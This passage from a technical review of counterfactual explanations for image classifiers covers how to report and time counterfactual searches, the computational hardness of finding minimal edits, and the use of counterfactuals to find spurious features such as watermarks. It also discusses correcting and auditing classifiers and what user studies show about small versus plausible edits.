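- Target: the prototype method normally chooses the easiest new class. Schut and colleagues assigned it random targets instead, and they suggest that this is why its digits looked less realistic than in the original paper. Boreiko and colleagues let an ensemble of all the classifiers in their comparison choose the targets, so that each classifier got the same ones.
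- Confidence: every search should stop at the same target probability. Even the same threshold can mean different things on two classifiers, so their probabilities need calibration first.
- Scoring model: the autoencoder, generator or encoder that computes a score should be the same for every method, and none of the methods should have used it in its search.

Repeated runs are also necessary. In the 2026 comparison, ACE's repair score on the squares averaged 38.8 over four runs, with a standard deviation of 38.8, so a single run could have put ACE near the top or at the bottom.

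### A minimum report

Anyone who publishes a counterfactual should give enough information for a reader to repeat the tests. The table gives an example with invented numbers for a 9 changed into a 4.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Digit network, 98.5% accurate, adversarial training, pixels from 0 to 1 |
| Original and target | Predicted as 9 with probability 0.97; target 4, chosen before the search |
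| Search | Name of the method, all weights and limits, random seed, one attempt, stops at 0.90 |
| Validity | Predicted as 4 with probability 0.91, measured on the saved file |
| Size | 18 of 784 pixels changed by more than half a brightness step; L1 distance 9.4 |
| Plausibility | IM1 of 0.82; real 4s average 0.70 and letters 1.05 with the same autoencoders |
| Second classifier | Copy with different starting weights also predicts 4; agrees with the original on 97% of unedited digits |
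| Selection | Drawn at random from 100 attempts, of which 93 succeeded |

The original picture and a map of the changes should appear next to the counterfactual, since no number shows where the edit is.

For a collection, the report should also give variation between pictures and variation between runs separately. DeDUCE's average AnoGAN score varied by only 0.72 between sets of digits, while six of its individual edits differed by up to 13 points. Readers also need a random sample of the results, including the failures. Bender, Kunz and colleagues printed every attempt for their sixteen faces and marked which ones had changed the classifier's answer. This sample revealed the masks and textures that the scores had not reflected.

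## Estimating the cost of a counterfactual

A published running time often covers only the search itself, with settings already chosen. Someone who wants to explain a thousand decisions also pays for failed searches, for finding good settings, and for any extra model that the method needs. The average cost of one valid counterfactual is roughly

$$C = \frac{K\,c\,R\,S}{q} + \frac{T}{N}$$

Here $K$ is the number of gradient evaluations in one run, $c$ is the compute each evaluation takes, $R$ is the number of restarts, $S$ is the number of settings tried for each input, and $q$ is the share of inputs on which the search succeeds. $T$ is the one-time compute for tuning and training, which is spread over $N$ valid counterfactuals.

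### Counting gradient evaluations

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a greedy search has to change 5 per cent of them, one per step, it needs about 7,500 gradient evaluations. A search within a distance budget, with five restarts of 75 steps, needs 375. The restarts are independent, so a graphics card can process all five together in 75 rounds, whereas the greedy steps have to run in sequence.

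The greedy search can catch up by changing several values per step. The table assumes that each value moves over its full range either in one step or in five steps of 0.2.

| Values changed per step | Evaluations, full-range changes | Evaluations, steps of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,526 | 37,630 |
| 5 | 1,506 | 7,526 |
| 20 | 377 | 1,882 |
| 100 | 76 | 377 |

Larger groups can make the edit less sparse. If inking either of two pixels would close a gap in a stroke, both have steep gradients at first. A search that changes two pixels per step inks both, while one that changes a single pixel per step inks one, recomputes the gradient, and skips the other because it no longer matters. Höltgen and colleagues ran JSMA with one pixel per step instead of the original two because it performed better on their digits, but they don't report the size of the difference. Restoring the changed values in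 groups and rerunning the classifier can remove some of the excess. With groups of 20, this takes about 377 forward runs for the photograph.

For small inputs, the greedy search needs fewer evaluations. Changing 5 per cent of a digit's pixels means changing 39 of them, which takes 39 evaluations with full-range changes, or up to 195 in steps of 0.2. With full-range changes, the two methods need the same number of evaluations at 7,500 values, the size of a colour picture of 50 by 50 pixels. The 5 per cent is an assumption, since nobody knows before the search how many values it will change. The greedy edit is also much sparser than one from an L1.5 or L2 budget.

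### The price of one evaluation

Each gradient evaluation takes one forward and one backward pass through the classifier, about as much work as three forward passes. It gives the derivatives for all the features at once, so the computing time depends mainly on the network. In 2024, Sadiku and colleagues used the nearest-neighbour term to compute 100 counterfactuals for each of two datasets on the same processor. This took 5.9 seconds for housing data with 12 features and 13.1 seconds for digits with 784. The digits had 65 times as many features and a larger network, but took only 2.2 times as long.

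Each evaluation takes 50 times as much computation with an ensemble of 50 networks. If one network takes 10 milliseconds per step, the 7,500 greedy steps take 75 seconds with a single network and about an hour with the ensemble, unless the networks run in parallel.

A plausibility term can take longer to compute than the classifier. Replacing the nearest-neighbour term with a Gaussian mixture raised the time for 100 digits from 13.1 to 55.3 seconds. The gap would be far wider for a photograph because its covariance matrix is much larger.

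### Measured times

Höltgen and colleagues timed four methods in 2021 on Nvidia Tesla T4 graphics cards, producing one digit at a time.

| Method | Average time (seconds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| DeDUCE | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| REVISE | 46.7 | 84.3 |
| Prototype method | 109.9 | 1.5 |

The standard deviation of REVISE's run time is nearly twice the average because some runs took particularly long, so a typical run probably took much less than the average of 46.7 seconds. The prototype method took almost the same time on every digit. Its software couldn't process digits in batches, so the gap would be wider for a large collection. Allowing fewer steps or making each one larger would speed up REVISE, though Höltgen and colleagues expect this to worsen its results.

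The S-CFE times of 13.1 and 55.3 seconds per 100 digits were measured on eight cores of an Intel Xeon Gold 6342 processor. They can't be compared directly with the T4 times because the hardware, classifiers and stopping rules differ. In the S-CFE experiment, the density-based baseline with an L1 penalty took 11.8 seconds, so limiting the search to 25 pixels added little time.

Sadiku and colleagues don't say whether their times include tuning, but a rough calculation suggests that most of it is left out. For each digit, they tried a range of plausibility weights from 0.001 to 1,000, ran a ten-step search for the weight on the classification loss, and tried three values for the number of neighbours. If the range consisted of the seven powers of ten, this makes 210 runs of 200 steps each, or 42,000 steps in total. If 13.1 seconds covered all of them, each step would take 0.3 milliseconds even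 with all 100 digits in one batch, which is hardly enough for a forward and a backward pass on a processor. If 13.1 seconds is the time for a single run, the full tuning would take about 46 minutes per 100 digits.

### Speed-ups among diffusion methods

Guo and colleagues report that MaskDiME is more than 30 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME. In their 2026 test, the methods added or removed smiles in 1,000 face photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, running on an Nvidia Tesla V100. Most of the speedup over DiME comes from using fewer denoising runs, about 60 instead of about 1,800.

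MaskDiME is faster than FastDiME, although both avoid DiME's inner denoising. Guo and colleagues attribute part of MaskDiME's speed to fewer retries. The method first tries a weight of 8 on the classification loss, then 10 and 15 if the search fails. An input that succeeds at the first weight takes a third as long as one that needs all three.

MaskDiME also uses about a tenth as much graphics memory as ACE and RCSB. A method that needs less memory can run faster because it can process more pictures at once.

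Speed-ups from different papers shouldn't be multiplied. The figures from Guo and colleagues imply that FastDiME is about 12 times as fast as DiME, while Sevellec and colleagues put the factor at roughly 20. Multiplying this 20 by MaskDiME's 2.5-fold speed-up over FastDiME would make MaskDiME 50 times as fast as DiME, well above the "over 30" that Guo and colleagues measured directly.

Sevellec and colleagues count arithmetic operations, a measure that does not depend on hardware. In their October 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10, CounterFlow takes 1.73 billion operations per counterfactual, and an older method with a separate generator for each pair of classes takes 3.93 billion. FastDiME takes about 900 times as many as CounterFlow.

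CounterFlow's figure is supposed to cover all 40 steps, but it seems too low for the size of its network. Dividing it by 40 gives 43 million operations per step for a network with 39 million parameters, or about one operation per parameter. Image networks normally apply each weight at many positions in the picture, so a step should take far more operations. The published figure may be for a single step. If so, a complete counterfactual takes about 69 billion operations, more than the older method, and CounterFlow's advantage over FastDiME shrinks to a factor of about 22, assuming FastDiME's figure covers all its steps.

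### Failures and tuning

A failed search often takes more steps than a successful one because it runs until it reaches the step limit. REVISE had a limit of 10,000 steps and failed on 26.8 per cent of the digit trials, so failures alone contributed about 2,700 steps to the average across all attempts. In the tuning runs, fewer than 5 per cent of the searches finished after step 4,000. Lowering the limit to 4,000 would therefore lose few results and shorten each failed search by 60 per cent.

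A greedy search with no random element fails the same way every time, so a retry needs a different step size, target or threshold. Random restarts can help, but an input that fails once is more likely than average to fail again. Dividing by $q$ averages the computation used by failed attempts over the successes, but it doesn't predict how many attempts a difficult input will need.

Tuning can take more computation than the searches themselves. Höltgen and colleagues tried nine combinations of distance weight and step size for REVISE, with limits of 50,000, 10,000 or 5,000 steps depending on the weight, so one digit could take up to 195,000 steps across the nine settings. Tuning is done only once if the chosen setting is then used for every input, as it was for REVISE. S-CFE uses separate weights for each input, so tuning must be repeated for each new explanation.

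### Training extra models

Methods that are cheap per picture sometimes need expensive preparation.

| Method | Preparation before the first counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Distance-budget search | None, if the classifier is already robust |
| Ensemble method | Training the other networks |
| DeDUCE | One pass over the training data, and retraining if the classifier lacks spectral normalisation |
| REVISE | Training an autoencoder |
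| MaskDiME | None, if a suitable diffusion model exists |
| SCE-LITE-HQ | Training a smoothed copy of the classifier |
| CounterFlow | Training the network that moves the pictures, and an encoder for pairing them |

Höltgen and colleagues consider about ten networks enough for reliable uncertainty estimates with the ensemble method. Using ten networks instead of 50 would cut the computation for training and for each gradient to a fifth.

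Zeid and Bender's SCE-LITE-HQ avoids training a generator, but it still requires training the smoothed copy for every new classifier, and that training includes adversarial attacks. CounterFlow's training also depends on the classifier. A team that updates its classifier weekly would have to repeat this training each week.

Whether the preparation saves time overall depends on the number of explanations. Suppose one method takes 10 seconds per counterfactual with no preparation, and another takes 0.1 seconds after ten hours of training. The second saves 9.9 seconds per counterfactual, so it makes up its training time after about 3,600 of them. For a doctor who wants to examine twenty scans, the first method is the better choice.

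A trial on about 50 randomly chosen inputs gives a usable estimate of the time per valid counterfactual. The estimate is the total time, including failures, divided by the number of valid results, plus a share of the tuning and training time. The median time is also useful because a few very long runs can dominate the average.

### Why the smallest edit is hard to find

None of this computation guarantees that the edit is the smallest possible. There are about $10^{47}$ sets of 25 pixels in a digit to check, each with many possible pixel values. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews what mathematicians have proved about avoiding such searches.

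The basic problem is to decide whether any change of at most a given size makes the classifier choose the target class. For some classifiers, an algorithm can do this in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For others, the problem is NP-complete. A proposed change can then be checked quickly, but a polynomial-time method for finding one would also solve thousands of other problems for which no such method is known. Most computer scientists believe that none exists. The ReLU networks in the table below are built from units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

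| Classifier | Smallest change | Smallest plausible change |
|---|---|---|
| Single linear classifier | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Decision tree | Polynomial time | No result listed |
| ReLU network | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Ensemble of linear classifiers | NP-complete | No result listed |
| Ensemble of decision trees | NP-hard (at least as difficult) | No result listed |

The results for plausible changes hold when the plausibility test can be any ReLU network. A simpler test can make the problem easier, as in Artelt and Hammer's convex method for linear classifiers. When Sadiku and colleagues ran that method on the housing data, reduced to eight components, it took 26.7 seconds per 100 counterfactuals, compared with 4.6 to 12.1 seconds for the versions of S-CFE on the same processor. A solver with guarantees is therefore practical for small linear problems.

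A logic puzzle shows why ReLU networks are difficult. Let the features $a$, $b$ and $c$ each be 0 for false or 1 for true, and take the rule "a or b or not c". One unit can compute

$$\max\big(0,\ 1 - a - b - (1-c)\big)$$

which is 1 if the input breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. A network with one such unit per rule can add up the broken rules. Finding an input for which its output is 0 then means solving the whole puzzle, and puzzles with many rules of this kind are a standard NP-complete problem.

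Artelt and colleagues use the same kind of puzzle to rule out efficient approximation. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value of Wachter's objective within even an exponentially large factor of the minimum. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, ensembles of trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, all with binary features. In the puzzle network, the weight on the distance can be made so small that the minimum is almost zero if the puzzle has a solution, while it is at least 1 if there is none. An algorithm with the guarantee could therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

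The approximation result is less discouraging for image classifiers than it sounds, because it concerns the worst case. In the puzzle network, the hard part is finding any valid input at all, which is rarely a problem with trained classifiers. DeDUCE never failed on digits, and MaskDiME hardly ever failed on ImageNet. The proofs also require binary features, which fit a yes-or-no questionnaire better than a photograph. Artelt and colleagues describe continuous features as largely unexplored, so it is still unknown how close gradient methods come to the best edit.

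They suggest settling for a counterfactual with reasonable properties rather than searching for the best one, and studying average cases instead of worst cases. They also accept that some applications may need exact answers, which would rule out certain kinds of classifier.

To partly check whether a 25-pixel edit could be smaller, we can restore each pixel in turn and rerun the classifier, which takes only 25 forward passes. Testing every pair takes another 300. If the classifier stops predicting the target class every time, no single change or pair of changes can be dropped. A different set of pixels could still give a smaller edit, so the result is accurately described as "the smallest edit found" rather than "the smallest edit".

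## Using counterfactuals to find model faults and to inform people

A counterfactual can expose a fault in a classifier even if it isn't the smallest one possible. It may be enough that the edit adds something unrelated to the target class. Boreiko and colleagues found the link between a stock-photo watermark and Granny Smith apples, mentioned earlier, this way in 2022, when they noticed marks resembling text in their L1.5 counterfactuals for that class. In one example, the classifier labelled a photograph as a bell pepper with 95 per cent confidence. After an edit that added such marks, it labelled the photograph as a Granny Smith with 94 per cent confidence.

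Almost none of the apple photographs used for training contained ordinary text, so the researchers suspected watermarks. They found watermarks on 90 of the class's 1,300 training images, and 53 of those images came from the picture agency iStockphoto. Other classes also contained watermarked photographs, but none seemed to have so many with the same mark.

### Testing the watermark

The classifier could have learned the association from the 53 photographs, but their existence doesn't prove that it did. Boreiko and colleagues therefore added an imitation of the iStockphoto watermark to the test photographs. The watermark alone changed the prediction for the bell pepper to Granny Smith, with a probability of 65 per cent. The table gives the results for three classifiers with and without the watermark. Precision is the share of "Granny Smith" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share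 of real Granny Smith photographs that the classifier recognises.

| Classifier | Accuracy, all classes (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.5 → 50.4 | 61.1 → 43.8 | 73.3 → 70.0 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.0 → 62.3 | 90.3 → 53.2 | 93.3 → 83.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 86.6 → 84.1 | 90.3 → 68.3 | 93.3 → 93.3 |

Precision fell in all three models. Boreiko and colleagues write that the number of missed apples stayed the same, but this is true only of EfficientNet-B7.

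The drop in precision comes from a small number of additional errors. The percentages are consistent with a test set containing 30 Granny Smith photographs. On that basis, the number of other objects labelled as Granny Smiths rose from 14 to 27 for the robust network, from 3 to 22 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and from 3 to 13 for EfficientNet-B7. If the other 999 classes were about the same size, the test set had roughly 30,000 photographs, and the watermark caused each network to mislabel fewer than one in a thousand of them as Granny Smiths.

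The watermark also caused many errors unrelated to apples. It lowered the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy by 13.7 points, or about 4,100 photographs. According to Boreiko and colleagues, lines in the watermark resemble features of classes such as bow, safety pin and reel. If those 4,100 errors had been spread evenly over 1,000 classes, Granny Smith would have gained about four, but it gained 19. The same calculation gives about two for the robust network, where Granny Smith gained 13, and about one for EfficientNet-B7, where it gained 10. The watermark therefore seems to be linked to the Granny Smith class, although the calculation is rough because photographs that were already misclassified can also change class.

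### The diving cages

The same researchers found a similar oddity in the shark classes. When they edited a photograph of a coral reef towards "tiger shark", a shark appeared from the left, but when they edited it towards "white shark", only a grid appeared. Many training photographs of white sharks show parts of the cage that protects the diver holding the camera. Grids appeared often for white sharks but not for tiger sharks or hammerheads, so a general fault in the search is unlikely to explain them.

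Boreiko and colleagues tested the watermark but report no similar test for the cages, so it is still only a well-supported suspicion that the classifier associates cages with white sharks. One could paste cage bars into photographs of reefs and compare the effect with that of a garden fence. One could also paint over the cages in photographs of white sharks and see how often the classifier still recognises the animal.

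In general, a counterfactual suggests a hypothesis that should then be tested with an intervention. The intervention also checks whether a person has described the edit correctly. For example, "text" was a reasonable description of the marks on the bell pepper, but a test with ordinary printed words might have found no effect, because the training photographs shared a particular watermark.

### Correcting a classifier with its own counterfactuals

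Once someone has confirmed a fault, counterfactuals can also help to remove it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of correcting classifiers that rely on a misleading feature. One of them, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), retrains the classifier on its own misleading counterfactuals:

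1. Generate several counterfactuals for each training picture. The study used SCE, the diffusion-based method with smoothed gradients, and made four per picture.
2. Ask a teacher, ideally a human expert, which class each edited picture really belongs to.
3. If the teacher agrees that the class has changed, discard the picture. The classifier used a legitimate feature.
4. If the teacher says that the class is still the original one, add the picture to the training data with its original label.
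5. Retrain the last layer of the classifier on the enlarged data set.

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise smiles by a bold watermark. A counterfactual for a serious face may then darken the watermark without changing the mouth. The teacher still labels the face as serious, so the training data gain an example of a previously rare combination, a serious face with a bold watermark.

Delzer and Bender used five kinds of pictures: artificial squares, smiling faces, blond hair, tissue samples from two hospitals, and ovarian follicles. For all but the follicles, they built datasets in which a misleading feature matched the class 98 per cent of the time, either in both classes or only one. Each dataset had 800 training and 200 validation pictures, so the rarest combination of class and misleading feature appeared in eight training pictures. They measured accuracy separately for each of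 the four combinations and averaged the results.

| Pictures | Uncorrected (%) | CFKD (%) | Best other method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, both classes | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 |
| Squares, one class | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 |
| Smiles, both classes | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 |
| Smiles, one class | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 |
| Blond hair, both classes | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Blond hair, one class | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 |
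| Tissue, both classes | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Tissue, one class | 75.4 | 75.4 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 82.7 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine cases. In the second tissue case it did not help, and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. Ordinary testing misses such faults because the validation pictures contain the same misleading correlation as the training pictures. Before correction, the first squares classifier scored 97.5 per cent on its validation pictures but 51.1 per cent on balanced test pictures.

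In the comparison, a second classifier trained on balanced data replaced the human teacher, so CFKD had the advantage of learning indirectly from pictures that the other methods never had. A human expert would have to judge 4,000 counterfactuals, four for each of 1,000 pictures, which would take about 11 hours at ten seconds each. Sidney Bender also helped develop both CFKD and SCE, so the study isn't an independent replication.

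The other four methods have a practical drawback, because they require labels showing which training pictures contain the misleading feature. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain these labels by clustering heat maps of the pixels that influenced each decision, but got usable labels in only five of the nine cases. For blond hair, where the misleading feature was the person's gender, the clusters often reflected the colour of the background instead. A CFKD teacher doesn't need these labels and only has to say what each picture shows.

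The study is better evidence about repairing faults than about discovering them, because the researchers knew every misleading feature in advance and the teacher never had to notice or name one. Finding an unknown fault still depends on a person looking at the pictures and questioning an unexpected feature, such as text on a pepper.

### Auditing medical classifiers

Doctors could use counterfactuals to examine a classifier's mistakes, and the disagreement about realism matters most for this use. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that the best image for checking a model is one close to the original that the classifier assigns to the target class, even if no disease would look like that. They don't use gradients, and they avoid generative models because a generator's own biases may affect the result.

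The method starts from pictures that the classifier labels as diseased. By covering parts of each picture and rerunning the classifier, it finds a small set of pixels that is enough to produce the "diseased" label and that changes the label when covered. For a new scan that the classifier labels as healthy, the method finds the most similar diseased picture and lists the values of its important pixels. It then places a small rectangle on the new scan and gradually moves the pixels inside it towards those values until the prediction changes. If that fails, it tries a larger rectangle. The printed algorithm smooths the edges last and doesn't rerun the classifier afterwards, so an implementation should add that check.

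Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scan slices and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative. On the brain scans, 85 per cent of attempts succeeded within a perceptual distance of 0.25, and on the skin lesions, 67 per cent succeeded within 0.48. The two generative methods in the comparison needed larger changes. On skin lesions, these generative methods succeeded more often once larger changes were allowed, sometimes by replacing the whole lesion.

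One of the brain scans contained a tumour that the classifier missed. A doctor who can see such a tumour could place the rectangle over it and find out how much its pixels would have to change before the classifier detected it. The doctor could not learn this from a realistic picture of some other tumour.

These results show that the edits are small, as intended, but not that they are useful. If editing a rectangle turns "healthy" into "tumour", the classifier may rely on brightness in that area, or the edit may only exploit a weak spot, as any adversarial example does. Changing the same rectangle by the same amount towards unrelated values would help to distinguish these cases. Kelly and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether clinicians find the pictures helpful.

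### Do people learn more from small edits?

Most claims that counterfactuals help people are based on intuition. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of 127 papers, only 36 of which included any evaluation with users. About 7 per cent compared competing methods.

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) directly tested small edits against plausible ones in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*. In November 2021, they recruited 100 people online to play a game about feeding aliens in a zoo. Players chose amounts of five plants twelve times, and a decision tree determined whether the pack of aliens grew or shrank. After every two choices, players saw which amounts would have given a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactual, while the other saw a plausible one, which had to be a real example from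 the tree's training data. Pack size measured how well a player had understood the tree.

The players who received the closest counterfactuals did better than those who received the plausible ones, although Kuhl and colleagues had expected the plausible ones to teach more. In a survey after the game, the two groups didn't differ in how useful or understandable they found the explanations. The researchers suggest that people find a counterfactual plausible when it resembles what actually happened, whether or not it resembles the training data.

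There may be a simpler reason. In the data behind the game, the pack grows with the amount of plant 2, but only if the amount of plant 4 is 1 or 2, or the amount of plant 5 is at least 4. Plants 1 and 3 have no effect. This invented round shows what each group might have seen.

| | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 | Plant 4 | Plant 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's choice | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Closest counterfactual | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
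| Nearest real example | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The closest counterfactual changes only the plant that matters, while the real example also changes two irrelevant plants, so the player can't tell which of the three differences helped. Real examples with irrelevant changes must have been common, because the training sample covered at most a third of the 32,768 possible combinations.

This result doesn't transfer directly to photographs. A change from 3 to 2 is easy to read, but the closest counterfactual for an ordinary image classifier is a set of scattered specks that nobody can see. The players also knew nothing about alien diets, so a plausible example couldn't draw on anything they already understood, whereas people know a lot about how a face or a digit should look.

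### Do people prefer larger edits?

In two studies, Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals by editing handwritten digits and simple doodles that a classifier had misclassified. The researchers then compared these edits with the output of four methods for the same pictures: a search modelled on Wachter's, the contrastive explanation method, the prototype method and REVISE.

People made larger, meaningful changes that brought the picture closer to a typical example of the new class, rather than the smallest possible edits. Delaney and colleagues conclude that the machine-made counterfactuals are not plausible explanations and that people prefer ones based on typical examples.

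The first conclusion is stronger than the second. The study measured what people draw, but they may learn more from edits they wouldn't draw. The participants also knew what a digit looks like but not which pixels the classifier responds to, so their edits reflect their own idea of the class. If the classifier relied on a scanner mark, no participant would have thought to draw it. The digits and doodles are also small, simple drawings, and human edits of photographs might look quite different.

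In an earlier experiment with photographs, described in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) taught people to tell similar bird species apart and measured how well they learned. Their method copies regions from a picture of the target class into the original, one at a time, until the prediction changes. The copying happens in the network's internal features. When a learner chose the wrong species during training, the counterfactual version of the lesson highlighted the matching regions in the two birds, such as the beaks.

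The participants were 26 graduate students in machine learning. In each session they studied two species with nine training pictures and then classified five test pictures from memory.

| Feedback after a mistake | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Only that the answer was wrong | 71.1 |
| Heat map of the predicted species | 74.3 |
| Counterfactual regions | 78.8 |

The counterfactuals did best, but the evidence is weak. Their advantage over plain feedback was significant only at the 87 per cent level, below the usual 95, and their advantage over heat maps only at 51 per cent. In a smaller test with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning, accuracy was 61.7 per cent without explanations and 72.4 per cent with counterfactuals. The experiment also tested knowledge of birds, so a learner could do well without understanding how the network makes mistakes.

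Few experiments measure whether people understand the model itself. The alien game experiment does, because players had to learn how a decision tree behaves. Delaney and colleagues also describe an experiment by Warren and colleagues with a simulated app that gives advice on drinking and driving. Counterfactuals improved people's understanding of the app's predictions more than causal explanations did. Both systems are far simpler than an image classifier. The participants who compared L1, L1.5 and L2 edits of photographs only rated the pictures, so their ratings don't show whether they understood the classifier.

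Researchers could use the watermark to test whether counterfactuals help people understand a photograph classifier. People who have seen the text-like marks in the counterfactuals should be better at predicting that the classifier will label a watermarked pepper as a Granny Smith. If they aren't, the counterfactuals have failed as explanations, even if they look good.

Until someone runs such tests, the choice of edit should depend on its purpose. A small edit is better for finding out what a classifier uses, as long as a person can see it, because every additional change is another possible reason for the new answer. For someone who doesn't know the target class and needs to recognise what the edit means, it is better to show a larger edit, or a typical example of the class beside the small edit. Either one should be labelled as partly a product of the data or the generator, since that part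 may have no effect on the classifier.

### One counterfactual or several

A single counterfactual can be correct and still mislead. In the invented round of the alien game, lowering plant 4 from 3 to 2 makes the pack grow, and so does raising plant 5 from 1 to 4. The closest counterfactual always shows the change to plant 4, however often the search is repeated, because that change is one unit instead of three. A player who sees only that change might wrongly conclude that plant 5 doesn't matter.

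The smallest edit that changes a classifier's output can hide its faults. For example, a face classifier might treat either a changed mouth or a bold watermark as evidence of a smile. If changing the mouth takes fewer pixels, the smallest edit leaves out the watermark and the classifier looks sound. Whoever publishes the explanation can also hide a fault deliberately by choosing which counterfactual to show. A bank whose classifier responds to both income and postcode could show every rejected applicant only the counterfactual about income.

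For each picture, Delzer and Bender want a set of counterfactuals that each change only one concept and together reveal all the features the classifier relies on. SCE finds them by blocking the changes it has already made. Random restarts are simpler, but they may return the same edit many times. A blocked search, however, uses up the main features after a few rounds and then has to change the class through features that hardly matter, so each counterfactual should appear with the size of its change and its target probability.

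Varying the target class or the original picture also helps reveal faults. The cages were suspected because another shark class gave a different result on the same reef, and the watermark because similar marks appeared on many different pictures. Goyal and colleagues measured the effect of such choices on their bird pictures. The most important region in the original stayed the same 78 per cent of the time when they replaced the comparison picture with another from the same species, but only 42 per cent of the time when they chose a different target species. An explanation of why a bird is not a cormorant may therefore be little help in understanding why it is not a gull.

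One counterfactual is enough to show that a particular change can alter a classifier's answer. Claiming that the classifier does not use some feature requires several, and the claim covers only the images and targets tested.
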